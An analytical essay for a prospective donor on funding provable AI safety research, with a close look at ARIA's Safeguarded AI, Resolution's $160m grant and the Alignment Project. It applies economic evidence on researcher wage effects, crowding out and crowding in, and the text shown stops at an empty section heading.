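Geoffrey Irving leads the nonprofit Resolution with money from Coefficient Giving. Its founders argue that theoretical work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, is still on the lower part of the curve. They write that small nonprofits have not yet changed how AI companies build their most powerful systems. A larger organisation, they say, can spread the costs of security and engineering over many projects and lets researchers combine partial results from different areas. They also calculate that if separate groups share ideas every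 six months and superintelligence arrives within a few years, the groups will have very few chances to learn from one another. The argument is plausible, but the founders have a reason to believe it because they are raising money for a large organisation.

Early money can also create room for more funding by giving people time to prepare. Coefficient Giving says that organisations need time to hire and plan, so it values money that arrives now above money that arrives in two years. GiveWell has seen small grants lead to large ones. For example, a $28m grant for mosquito nets in Nigeria followed a much smaller grant to scope the project. ARIA's theory grants might similarly create opportunities for a donor who arrives in 2028.

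The case for increasing returns in provable safety is strongest for guarantees about AI systems themselves. Formal verification of ordinary software is an established field, but hardly anyone has verified a world model of the kind that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, so some of the first money has to go toward working out how to do it.

### When the limit is people

Like surgeons for Smile Train, people who can write a good specification or see how to approach a proof may be the scarce input in provable safety. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, notes that if researchers are the only input, spending E equals their number N times their average wage w. A funder can raise E, but if N cannot grow, the whole increase goes into w. Romer treats this as separate from the usual worry about additionality, because total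 spending can rise by the full value of the subsidy and still pay for no extra research.

As an invented example, suppose ARIA's £17m a year pays 100 researchers £170,000 each, and the donor adds £10m a year. If nobody else can do the work, the same 100 people each earn £270,000. If the number of researchers instead rises in proportion to pay, pay settles at about £214,000 and the field has 126 people. The donor's £10m pays for 47 of them, but ARIA's £17m now pays for only 79. The field has therefore gained 26 researchers, at a cost to the donor of more than £380,000 each.

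Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, compared US government research spending with the pay of scientists and engineers in the Current Population Survey, a large household survey. Pay rose significantly with government spending, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) reported that his data ran from 1968 to 1994, and that civil, mining, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, saw no such gains. This makes it less likely that a general rise in engineers' pay explains the result, but other defence spending, such as orders for aircraft, may have raised demand for the same people.

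Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of how well research policy works may be 30 to 50% too high. If a standard estimate credits a programme with 100 units of extra research, the real figure would be between 67 and 77. Forbes ASAP told its readers that most of the money had gone into higher salaries, which is more than Goolsbee's estimate implies. Goolsbee also found that companies with no federal money had to pay the higher wages too, and so could afford less research. Philanthropists who fund provable safety face the same problem when ARIA hires, as does ARIA when philanthropists hire.

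Goolsbee acknowledged that the supply of scientists and engineers responds to pay over time. Romer doubted that it responded well, because students could not see what they would earn. His assistant asked 60 leading graduate departments in science and engineering for information about their programmes, and none sent the distribution of graduates' salaries, whereas seven of ten business schools did. A mathematician in 2026 probably has a better idea of what AI companies pay.

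Later evidence on government research spending in general is more encouraging. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, found that a 10% increase in government-financed R&D brought 5% to 6% more private R&D in the same industry or firm. Higher wages could explain some of that rise, so the donor would want to know how many more people companies employed. The finding also covers whole industries, which can train and recruit over many years, whereas ARIA's programme lasts three and a half years and needs rare skills. Goolsbee's result is therefore probably the better guide to it.

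A short burst of money can also disrupt the market for researchers. According to *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, the rapid growth of the NIH budget between 1998 and 2003, and the slowdown that followed, caused substantial adjustment problems in that market. Safeguarded AI ends in late 2027. If nothing replaces it, the donor may find specialists easier to hire in 2028 than in 2026, unless they have already left for other work.

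### Bidding for the same researchers

Coefficient Giving's description of AI safety in 2026 fits the case where a shortage of people limits the work: "There are more promising projects than there are people to work on them." It encourages its grantees to consider higher salaries to compete for talent. Its own impact is limited mainly by staff time, much as GiveWell's once was by research capacity. A good project can therefore go unfunded even when the largest funder has plenty of money, because nobody has had time to assess it. A donor who can assess such projects herself still has room to give.

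Coefficient Giving's $160m grant to Resolution is its largest for AI safety. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution explains that $108m is a base and the other $52m depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. The condition is like GiveWell's scenarios written into a contract, since Resolution gets about a third of the money only after showing that it can use it. Resolution says its pay is well above nonprofit and academic norms, but below what the leading AI companies offer once shares are included.

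Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and other founders came from its alignment team, which ran the £30m Alignment Project. The rest came from Timaeus, a small research nonprofit. Philanthropic money has thus paid for researchers to leave a publicly funded team. They may achieve more at Resolution, with more colleagues and computing power, so the move could still be good for the field. But counting Resolution's staff would overstate what the grant added, and the Institute may have to spend some of its new £120m replacing the researchers who left.

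Resolution's founders write that a shortage of experienced researchers to join founding teams limits how fast funders can spend, and that they may worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people. They want 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and do not currently plan to hire researchers who still need substantial mentoring. Junior posts and training therefore probably have more room for funding than another senior team does, and funding them raises N as well as w.

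Resolution and ARIA are likely to compete for some mathematicians but few security engineers. Part of Resolution's work seeks *asymptotic guarantees*, which are theorems that a training method will bring the chance of unsafe behaviour down to a tolerable level if the training time, the amount of data and similar quantities are large enough. They rest on assumptions about training that may not hold in practice, and Resolution does not aim to prove them for neural networks. This work is close to provable safety but falls short of a checked proof about a real system. ARIA's theorists mostly model other things, such as control systems and software, but many work at universities, and Resolution says it pays more than universities do.

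AI labour could ease the shortage of specialists. Resolution plans to spend heavily on computing power for AI systems that do mathematics and run experiments. A single funder hardly affects the price of computing power, but can push up the pay of proof theorists. Ammann hopes that ARIA's tools will let a small human team direct and audit a much larger fleet of AI agents. If they do, ARIA's spending on tools will make each specialist more productive, and a donor's grant for applications will achieve more even if the number of specialists doesn't grow. Resolution's founders warn that AI systems still lack the best researchers' judgement about which theorems are worth proving, so people with that judgement may remain scarce.

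### What ARIA's budget says about room

In May 2026, ARIA's tooling strand was fully funded, while the applications strand still had money to allocate. This does not show that tooling has no room for more funding or that applications have plenty.

ARIA's programme is "fully funded" in the sense that ARIA has allocated all of the budget it set, but the next tooling project could still clear the donor's bar. The best proposal that ARIA turned down would be better evidence of whether it does. With the budget allocated, a new tooling project is unlikely to get money from this programme, so a grant to one would probably be additional. An additional grant is not necessarily valuable, though, and in the square-root model the next pound spent on tooling has lost half its value. Maintaining the toolkit after 2027 is a separate use of money with its own room for more funding.

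Unallocated money in the applications strand has the opposite effect on additionality. A strong cybersecurity team can apply to ARIA, so a donor who funds it may be replacing available public money. The tools may make the next pound spent on applications more valuable than ever, but ARIA is ready to supply that pound.

Under the terms of its call, ARIA may make no awards in a given quarter, pause the call or close it early, and it has yet to confirm the dates of the next round. These terms show that ARIA would rather hold money back than fund weak proposals. They do not show that good proposals are scarce, because a public funder might reserve the same rights however many good proposals it expected. The unspent money does not show scarcity either, because ARIA had dropped its round for physical systems and was still choosing what to fund instead.

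ARIA's present call covers cybersecurity, and Ammann has not decided whether to open another in 2027. Her list of possible targets includes energy grids, medical devices and other physical systems, but a team that wants to verify one of them has no open ARIA call to apply to. The donor could ask ARIA which teams it thought were good but out of scope, then ask those teams whether they have the people to start.

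## Crowding out: when public money replaces private giving

The donor's calculations so far have assumed that other philanthropists keep giving £10m a year while ARIA adds £17m. Those philanthropists might decide that provable safety now has enough money and give less to it. ARIA's spending would then have *crowded out* some of theirs, and the field's funding would have grown by less than £17m. Economists have studied crowding out for decades, mostly among ordinary charities, and the theory starts from a proof that it can be complete.

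### Two donors and a tax

Warr (1982), in *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity*, and Roberts (1984), in *A Positive Model of Private Charity and Public Transfers*, reached the result independently. The simplest case has two donors, Anna and Ben. Each has 100 to divide between their own consumption, x, and gifts to a public good, which benefits both of them whoever pays for it. Safer AI is a fair example. If G is the total spent on the public good, the satisfaction of each donor is

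U = ln x + ln G

Each donor takes the other's gift as given and stops giving when another pound would do as much good if the donor kept it. With this formula, that happens when the amount each donor keeps, x, equals the total given, G. If each gives g, then x = 100 − g and G = 2g, so each gives 33.3 and the total is 66.7.

Now the government taxes each of them 10 and spends the 20 on the same good. Each has 90 − g left, and the total is 2g + 20. Setting these equal gives g = 23.3. Each gift has fallen by the amount of the tax, so the total is still 66.7.

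Roberts's proof does not depend on logarithms. The tax takes 10 from Anna and adds it to the public good. If she cuts her gift by 10, she is back where she started. The tax has not given her any better combination of private spending and public good, so her old choice is still the best one. The same is true for Ben. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, derived an odder result from similar reasoning. If the government moves 10 of income from Anna to Ben, she gives 23.3, he gives 43.3 and the total stays at 66.7.

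The proof works only while the donors have gifts left to cut. Andreoni and Bergstrom (1996), in *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?*, summarise a result from Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's *On the private provision of public goods* (1986), that neutrality generally fails once the state takes more from someone than that person was giving. If the tax is 40 each, Anna and Ben stop giving altogether and the total rises to 80. Andreoni and Bergstrom argue that this matters because private gifts leave a public good underfunded. Anna and Ben would both be happier if each gave 50, but neither will do so alone. A government that wanted to fund the good properly would have to tax people by more than they had been giving.

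### Taxpayers who never gave

Suppose instead that the 20 comes from people who never gave to the public good. Anna and Ben keep their full 100, so 100 − g = 2g + 20 and each gives 26.7. The total rises from 66.7 to 73.3. Their combined gifts fall by 13.3 in response to 20 of public money, so crowding out is two-thirds. In effect, they receive a windfall and spend part of it on themselves.

British funding of provable safety resembles this second case. ARIA's £17m a year costs about 25p per person in the country, and hardly any of those people had ever given that much to provable safety. The largest private funders of AI safety are American and pay little of the British tax that funds ARIA. The strict theorem therefore does not apply, and the British government can increase total spending on the field even if every donor behaves as the theory assumes.

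However, the two-thirds figure should not be carried over, because it assumes two donors who give equal weight to their own consumption and the public good. With one donor, crowding out would be a half. With ten, it would be about 91%, because each donor leaves more of the giving to the others.

### Three premises

The theorem assumes that donors care only about the total. Andreoni (1990) replaced this assumption with *impure altruism*, in which people also get satisfaction from the act of giving, often called a "warm glow". Paying a tax does not provide that satisfaction, so a pound taken in tax does not fully replace a pound given. If Anna and Ben each add ½ ln g to their satisfaction, they give 50 each without a tax. With the tax of 10 each, they cut their gifts by 14.5 in total instead of 20.

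Most donors probably don't care only about the total. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni 1988) showed that if they did, the share of people who give would shrink towards zero as the population grew. Yet about 60% of Americans and 64% of Canadians report giving to charity each year. *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods* (Bernheim 1986) likewise concluded that the assumption has untenable implications. In its model, donors offset even taxes on earnings, which ought to change how much people work. Provable safety has only a handful of donors, as the pure theory predicts, but a simpler explanation is that few people have heard of it.

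Donors must also know what the government is spending. *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, a research review by De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking, concluded that donors know very little about the public funding charities receive. If Anna and Ben notice the tax but not what it buys, they treat it as lost income. Each then gives 30, and the total rises to 80.

The remaining premise, that everyone who pays the tax was already giving at least the amount of their tax, is plainly false for a £59m programme funded by a whole country's taxpayers.

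| Case | Gifts before | Public money | Gifts after | Total after | Gifts lost per 1 of public money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donors pay a tax of 10 each | 66.7 | 20 | 46.7 | 66.7 | 1.00 |
| Donors pay a tax of 40 each | 66.7 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0.83 |
| Other people pay the tax | 66.7 | 20 | 53.3 | 73.3 | 0.67 |
| Donors pay 10 each and do not know what it buys | 66.7 | 20 | 60 | 80 | 0.33 |
| Donors pay 10 each and enjoy giving | 100 | 20 | 85.5 | 105.5 | 0.72 |

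### Laboratories and charities

De Wit and Bekkers (2017), in *Government support and charitable donations*, collected the existing estimates of crowding out. About two-thirds were negative, meaning that private gifts were lower where government support was higher, and a third were positive. The average depended heavily on the method: an additional dollar of government support was associated with a $0.64 fall in donations in experiments, but a $0.06 rise in studies of real donations.

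The experiments give each participant a small sum to divide between themselves and a public good, and then impose a compulsory contribution. Their average estimate of crowding out is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval from $0.58 to $0.70 per dollar of tax. This is close to the two-thirds in the example, but the two aren't comparable because the participants pay the tax themselves, so the pure theory implies a full dollar. The shortfall is evidence that people value giving for its own sake, even in a laboratory. Experiments probably still overstate crowding out outside the laboratory, because the groups are small and the experimenter tells everyone about the tax.

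Studies of real donations have the opposite problem. Andreoni (2019), in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, gives the example of a natural disaster, after which both the government and private donors send more money to the Red Cross. A simple correlation would suggest that public grants attract gifts, even though the disaster caused both. The same could easily happen in AI safety. Coefficient Giving's commitments grew about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while Safeguarded AI was running, but rapid progress in AI gave public and private funders alike a reason to spend. The average of +$0.06 is therefore probably too favourable to public money, and the true figure for ordinary charities probably lies between the two.

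One way around the problem is to look at changes in grants that are unrelated to need, such as those caused by which politicians represent an area. Studies that made this kind of correction found much more crowding out. An early one by Abigail Payne estimated it at about 50%. *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011) followed more than 8,000 American charities and found that donations fell by about three quarters of the value of a government grant.

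About 70% of that fall came from charities cutting back their fundraising after they received the grant. A $100,000 grant reduced donations by about $75,000, more than $50,000 of it because the charity cut its fundraising. Andreoni's explanation is that many charities set a target for the year and stop fundraising when they reach it, even if another dollar spent on fundraising would bring in more than a dollar. Andreoni and Payne found that the direct response of donors accounted for between slightly below zero and 30% of the crowding out, depending on which charities they included.

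In provable safety, fundraising mostly means writing proposals. A team with one of ARIA's cybersecurity grants can pay its staff for a while, and its leader would probably rather work on proofs than apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Philanthropic money for that team would then fall without any philanthropist deciding to give less. A donor who received no proposals from ARIA's grantees might conclude that they had no use for more money, but she could be wrong. To find out, she would have to ask them what they would do with it.

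IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* concludes that there is little evidence of crowding out. De Wit and Bekkers also found that studies of subsidies to organisations were less likely to show crowding out than studies of direct government spending, and that central government support was associated with higher donations. ARIA's grants are central government subsidies to organisations, so these findings are mildly reassuring. However, almost all of the evidence concerns households giving to established charities, while provable safety depends on a few institutions.

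### Professional funders

A professional funder is closer to the donor in the original theory than most households are. Its staff keep track of public programmes as part of their job. It usually has an explicit aim, and a grant that ARIA has already made advances that aim as well as one of its own would. Its staff may enjoy the credit for building a field, but if the funder uses a funding bar, that limits how far this can influence its grants.

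Taxes matter much less for foundations. De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking point out that many countries exempt foundations from tax, so an exempt foundation has no reason to feel that it has already paid for a public programme. If it gives less, it would be because the programme has reduced the need.

That reason can be enough for nearly complete crowding out. As an invented example, a foundation has £1,000m a year and would give 2% of it, or £20m, to provable safety if nobody else did. Suppose it values provable safety and its other causes by the same logarithmic formula as before, but with weights of 0.02 and 0.98. It will then want total spending on provable safety, S, to equal 2% of its own budget and the public money, P, combined:

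S = 0.02 × (1,000 + P)

When ARIA spends £17m a year, S rises from £20m to £20.34m. The foundation supplies only £3.34m of that, so it has cut its gift by 98p for every pound that ARIA spends, even though it pays no British tax. Anna and Ben cut theirs by less because they divided their money between one cause and themselves, whereas a foundation can spread the money thinly across many other causes. A funder with a fixed bar would cut its gift by the full £17m, provided it had been funding everything above the bar.

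That condition may well fail, because Coefficient Giving is short of staff time and some projects above its bar get nothing. If ARIA funds one of those projects, it displaces no philanthropic money. The example also depends on ARIA's money being a perfect substitute for the foundation's. A foundation that wants guarantees about AI systems themselves would have little reason to give less because ARIA spends on cybersecurity, and it might give more if ARIA's tools complement its projects.

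The best evidence on how foundations behave comes from Canada. *Crowding Oot* (Andreoni and Payne, 2013) uses up to 15 years of tax filings from more than 13,000 social welfare and community service charities. Unlike American filings, these separate gifts by individuals from money given by foundations and other charities. Total crowding out was between 83% and 98%, and again most of it came from reduced fundraising. Direct gifts from individuals rose in response to public grants, while giving by foundations and other charities fell, accounting for about a third of the measured crowding out. Andreoni and Payne suggest that foundations already know how good a charity is, so they learn little from a government grant except that their own money is now less necessary.

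That reasoning applies well to AI safety, where the main funders know the organisations personally. The size of the effect transfers less well, because a Canadian welfare charity can usually find another local funder, and the estimate is an average over thousands of charities that vary a good deal. In a field with perhaps five important funders, one programme officer's decision could determine whether a project sees no crowding out or complete crowding out.

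There seems to be no published case of an AI safety funder cutting or declining a provable safety grant because of public money. This is weak evidence that it does not happen, because funders seldom explain their rejections and would have little reason to announce one made for this reason. Growth in funders' total budgets does not rule it out either, because Coefficient Giving could have left formal verification to ARIA while its total spending still grew.

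### Lost money and released money

When Anna and Ben cut their gifts, they spend the difference on themselves, so the money is *lost* to giving. When a foundation cuts its gift to provable safety, it normally still has to give the money to somebody, so the money is *released* for another cause. Economists call both crowding out, but they are very different for a donor who wants to know what ARIA's £59m has achieved. The public programme has partly paid for donors' personal spending if the money was lost, and for other causes such as biosecurity or malaria nets if it was released.

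Roberts offered crowding out as an account of American poor relief in the 1930s, and his evidence contains both kinds. In 120 urban areas, public spending on relief rose from $315m in 1932 to more than $1,000m in 1935, in 1929 dollars, while private spending fell from $72m to under $15m. He then followed one charity, the New York Association for Improving the Condition of the Poor, for longer:

| New York Association, 1929 dollars | 1928 | 1932 | 1938 |
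|---|---|---|---|
| Donations, excluding legacies | $0.90m | $2.00m | $0.60m |
| Spending on material relief | $0.57m | $1.68m | $0.56m |
| All other spending | $0.75m | $1.43m | $1.34m |

The Association's direct aid to the poor fell by two-thirds after 1932, but its other spending hardly changed and was still far above its 1928 level. It had handed many families over to public relief departments, and a social work journal reported in 1939 that it saw a chance to expand its health work. The charity itself freed money from relief for other work. Its donors also gave much less, and it is unknown whether they spent that money on themselves or gave it to another charity.

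Roberts considered the alternative explanation that donors gave less because the Depression had made them poorer. He pointed out that in the depression of 1890–94, when public relief in New York grew by only 15%, the Association's spending quadrupled. His answer is reasonable, but it uses evidence from only one organisation, and the need for its relief may have been lower by 1938 than in 1932.

The distinction also helps explain why studies disagree. Roberts noted that earlier researchers had compared public welfare spending with total charitable deductions, a large part of which were gifts to churches. One such study found that each dollar of welfare spending reduced private giving by 28 cents, and another found a small positive relationship. If donors respond to public relief by giving to a hospital or a church instead, total giving does not change, and a researcher who looks only at the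 total will find no crowding out even if every private dollar has left poor relief. Andreoni and Payne's charity-level data have the opposite weakness, because they show that a foundation gave less to a charity that won a grant but not where the money went. Andreoni and Payne call the reduction a potential loss to the charitable sector, but it seems at least as likely that the foundations gave the money to charities without grants.

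A more direct test is to see which causes people support. De Wit, Neumayr and colleagues (2018), in *Do government expenditures shift private philanthropic donations*, compared 126,923 people in 19 countries. Where governments spent more on health and social protection, more people gave to the environment, international aid and the arts, as one would expect if public spending freed donors to support other causes. However, government spending was not associated with the amounts people gave to each cause. Countries with generous welfare states also differ from others in wealth and culture, so comparing countries cannot show that the spending caused the difference. The same four researchers (2026), in *Does Public Funding Discourage or Shift Private Philanthropic Donation?*, wrote that there was still no definitive answer to whether public funding deters gifts or moves them elsewhere.

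For AI safety funders, release is much the more plausible of the two. Coefficient Giving spends money that its donors have already set aside for philanthropy, and its staff routinely compare causes. Money it did not spend on provable safety would probably go to the rest of its AI safety programme first. A foundation could also keep the money and give it later. Individual donors are harder to predict. Someone who gives to provable safety out of an interest in mathematics might not give to anything else.

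Release also changes the value of the donor's own £10m. In the logarithmic model, with philanthropists at £10m and ARIA at £17m, the next pound is worth 37% of what it was before ARIA arrived. If the philanthropists respond by cutting their giving by half of ARIA's spending, to £1.5m, total spending is £18.5m and the next pound is worth 54%. If they leave altogether, it is worth 59%. Her money therefore does more in this field as other funders withdraw, but less in the fields they move to.

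She may therefore learn more from programme officers at other foundations than from any of these estimates. She could ask whether they have declined a provable safety proposal since 2024 because ARIA might pay for it, and what they funded instead.

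## Crowding in: when public money attracts other money

ARIA's spending *crowds in* philanthropic money when it causes a philanthropist to spend more on provable safety than she otherwise would. For example, a programme officer may accept a proposal because ARIA has already funded it, even if she turned down another that ARIA might fund. Crowding in and crowding out can also happen at the same foundation. It might give less to proof tools, which ARIA now pays for, and more to teams that use them. An estimate for a whole field is therefore the net of the two effects.

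### Why one grant might bring another

A public grant can signal to other funders that a team is good. Suppose a foundation thinks a verification team has a 30% chance of being good, and that ARIA funds 60% of the good teams that apply and 10% of the weak ones. If the team wins a grant, the foundation should raise its estimate to 72% (0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72). A foundation that was already 90% sure would only move to 98%. The signal matters most to funders who know little about the field, and less to Coefficient Giving, whose staff know many of the teams. It brings in money only if the team can use more than ARIA has given it.

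Sometimes a signal only redirects money. If the foundation learns that ARIA rejected the team, its estimate falls to 16% on the same figures, and it may support a team that ARIA accepted instead. The field then has better projects but no more funding.

Public money can attract private money when a project has a large fixed cost. Suppose a library of verified components is useless until £5m has been spent on it, and private donors would give £2m between them only if the library could be finished. A public grant of £3m brings in their £2m, but a grant of £5m leaves nothing for them to fund. The public funder therefore has to stop short of the full cost, and donors have to believe that it will not pay the rest. ARIA's cancelled machine-learning award, which required bidders to find £3.6m elsewhere, had this structure.

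Open tools such as ARIA's can attract money if they complement a foundation's own grants, because more application projects may then meet its funding standard. For this to happen, the tools have to work outside the teams that built them, and other organisations have to accept the results. Ammann points out that a regulator needs good reason to believe that a proof is about the system a company actually sells.

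Public grants can also train people whom other funders later employ. This attracts money if a shortage of people was holding those funders back, as Coefficient Giving says it is in AI safety. The grants must last long enough for people to learn the subject, and those people must stay in the field afterwards.

Finally, a public programme can show that something is possible. Ammann hopes that working systems with quantitative guarantees will change what engineers and policymakers believe is achievable, and expects this effect to build slowly. The demonstration has to convince sceptics, on a system they care about. But if ARIA's eight cybersecurity teams spend £22m and verify little that matters, other funders may conclude that the field is not ready for their money.

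### Good researchers attract both kinds of money

Private money arriving after public money doesn't show that any of these mechanisms was at work. Suppose a strong university receives $10m from the federal government and $5m from private donors, while a weak one receives $2m and $1m. Comparing them suggests that each federal dollar brings 50 cents of private money. The comparison would give the same result if donors ignored federal grants and simply favored good research.

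In *Does Federal Funding "Crowd In" Private Funding of Science?*, Diamond (1999) compared American totals for federal and private spending on basic research over several decades and concluded that federal money attracted private money. However, he had only one observation a year for one country, and governments and companies are both likely to spend more in years when science looks promising.

The usual remedy is an *instrument*, something that changes the amount of public money for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research and affects private money in no other way. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen used defence budgets. They used the national defence total and each industry's usual share of it to predict how much defence research money the industry would receive. Governments raise defence budgets because of wars and politics, not because research in the aircraft industry has become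 more promising, so the predicted changes are a fairly clean test of how public money affects private money.

Private R&D rose with government-financed R&D, and an analysis of pay and employment suggests that companies hired more R&D staff rather than just raising pay. That is the most encouraging finding in this literature for a donor who worries that public money only raises salaries. But a defence ministry also buys aircraft and software, so a company may do more research in the hope of winning orders. ARIA buys no finished products, and companies' reactions are a poor guide to how foundations will react.

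Evidence on universities is closer to the donor's situation. In *Measuring the Effect of Federal Research Funding on Private Donations at Research Universities* (2001), Abigail Payne, who had found crowding out among charities, followed individual universities over time and used instruments for federal funding. An extra federal dollar raised private donations by about 65 cents at research universities, but seems to have slightly reduced them at other universities. This fits the idea that federal grants signal research quality, which matters more to donors at research universities. Donations can also pay for buildings or scholarships, so the 65 cents may not have gone to the research the government was funding.

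*The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding* (Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman, 2016) estimates that, within individual academic fields at American universities, a 1% rise in federal research funding was associated with rises of 0.41% in funding from nonprofits, 0.47% from industry and 0.22% from state and local government. The paper studies changes to remove fixed differences between departments, and uses past funding as the instrument. This accounts for a department that has always been good, but may not account for one that is steadily improving, because its past funding would also reflect the improvement.

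Percentages can make the effect look larger than it is. If federal agencies spend ten times as much as nonprofits in a field, a 0.41% rise in nonprofit funding for every 1% rise in federal funding means about four cents of nonprofit money per federal dollar. With ARIA at £17m a year and philanthropists at £10m, the same percentages would give 24p per pound. Even that figure is doubtful for provable safety. Lanahan and colleagues studied changes in established fields, whereas ARIA started from very little public funding and reached £17m a year almost at once, a change that percentages don't describe well.

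The most direct evidence for signalling comes from charities in general. In *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants* (2014), Heutel used the tax returns of American nonprofits and found that government grants increased private donations. The effect was stronger for younger charities, about which donors know less. Signalling would produce this pattern, although young charities also tend to grow for other reasons. Andreoni and Payne found heavy crowding out in similar data, so the sign of the effect depends on the choice of charities and instruments. Heutel's idea that information matters for new organisations therefore deserves more weight than the size of his estimate.

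### The Alignment Project

The closest thing to a test of crowding in for provable safety is the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers that the AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025 with over £15m. New partners and £12m of additional money then raised the total to £27m, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at an average of about £450,000 each. The winners work in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

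The list of backers is long, but AISI's announcement of the awards puts a figure on only one of them.

| Kind of backer | Backers | Amount in AISI's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Public | AISI, the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, UK Research and Innovation, ARIA | None given |
| Mixed public and private | Canadian Institute for Advanced Research | None given |
| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | £5.6m from OpenAI |
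| Philanthropic | Schmidt Sciences, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, Renaissance Philanthropy | None given |
| Venture capital | Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures | None given |

OpenAI's £5.6m is 21% of the total, so companies supplied at least that share and public bodies at most 79%. The philanthropic share could be anything from almost nothing to more than half. This makes the crowding-in ratio very uncertain. Other backers added 35p for each public pound if public bodies supplied £20m, but £1.70 if they supplied £10m.

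Some backers may have given little or no cash. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes Renaissance Philanthropy as supporting the administration of OpenAI's grant, which does not require giving its own money. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Amazon Web Services and Anthropic would provide computing resources, and that the venture capital was for commercial projects. Computing credits usually cost a cloud company less than their list price, and an investment made for a return is not a gift.

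The number of projects that concern formal guarantees is also uncertain. Two of the fund's advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, describe the Alignment Project as seeking provable guarantees of alignment, and AISI invited work in computational complexity theory partly for that reason. The three projects that AISI chose to illustrate the range are further away:

- LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The components communicate in natural language, so the check is not a formal proof.
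- Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying the rules and incentives around AI systems, and what happens when a system remembers or deliberately forgets.
- Two Stanford researchers are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. This is a mathematical prediction about training, not a certificate for a finished system.

If a tenth of the money went to formal guarantees, that would be £2.7m, about the cost of one of ARIA's cybersecurity projects. Even if every project counted as work on formal guarantees, the total would be £27m, less than half of Safeguarded AI's budget.

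The government expected a second round in the summer of 2026. By August, UK AISI had closed applications and written in *The Alignment Project* that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to run other academic grant programmes. One plausible reason is that Irving and others from the alignment team had left to found Resolution. The partners had a shared fund to give to for only one round, so it did not keep attracting private money every year.

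### New money or moved money

The partners' contributions let the Alignment Project fund more projects. At the average grant size, £15m would have paid for about 33 projects, and the extra £12m paid for about 27 more. OpenAI's share would cover about 12 of those. OpenAI wrote that its grant created no new programme or selection process, but increased the number of already vetted projects the fund could support in that round. This is good evidence of additionality within the fund, unless AISI would have found the same money elsewhere.

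It is also the best evidence that covering shared fixed costs can attract other money. AISI had to find reviewers, assess more than 800 applications and help the shortlisted teams improve their proposals. OpenAI could then add £5.6m without repeating that work, and it cited AISI's existing grantmaking process and pool of reviewed proposals as reasons for choosing the fund. This is OpenAI's account of its own giving, so it calls for some caution, but it makes practical sense.

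Much of this money might have gone to AI safety anyway. OpenAI had already paid for outside alignment research in a $10m round, announced in late 2023 with support from Eric Schmidt, so it might have given some of the £5.6m to independent researchers regardless. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund exists to support AI safety, so its contribution would probably have gone to the field in any case, as would most of the money from Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund. Schmidt Sciences funds many kinds of science and could have spent its share outside AI safety, but it already had a $10m AI safety programme. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are the most likely sources of new support, though some of what they gave was computing power.

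ARIA's contribution raises a smaller accounting problem. If it came out of Safeguarded AI's £59m, adding that budget to the Alignment Project's £27m counts the contribution twice. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public research funder, may also have moved money from other research. Such transfers can be sensible, but they are not evidence that public money attracts private money.

Moving money within AI safety can still change what researchers work on. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the Institute explained that it deliberately chose areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. Economists at Yale and MIT probably would not have applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund instead. If the partners' money would otherwise have supported established safety groups, it replaced some familiar work with work by people new to the field, and donors have to decide whether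 they prefer the new work.

The Alignment Project's rules suggest that AISI worried less than it might have about funding work that would have happened anyway. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and whether the team is likely to deliver. None covers whether the work would happen without the grant. AISI's Challenge Fund, a separate scheme, invites research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to UK AISI's *Grants*. The Alignment Project did ask applicants to justify why they needed its help, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), but applicants can usually write a convincing justification in a few sentences.

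The rules also did not encourage individual projects to bring in money. The Alignment Project pays all of a project's eligible costs and allows, but does not require, other funders to contribute. It does not pay for training, because it expects teams to have the necessary skills already. It also recommends that projects AISI funds directly last four to six months, which applicants said left little time to recruit. The fund may have attracted established researchers to AI safety, but it was not a good way to train new ones.

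The largest sum that followed AISI's work on alignment went to people who left it. Coefficient Giving's $160m (about £120m) for Resolution is more than four times the Alignment Project's total. Working for the government had brought Irving's team together, and Resolution now has a small budget to fund outside researchers, which could replace part of what the Alignment Project did. But not all of the £120m counts as crowding in, because Coefficient Giving was already increasing its spending on AI safety rapidly and would probably have given much of the money to other AI safety groups. Irving might also have raised money without having worked for the government. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder at first, but Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it can show success. If it does, the donor could ask the later funders whether AISI's record or Coefficient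 Giving's grant persuaded them.

### Two American programmes

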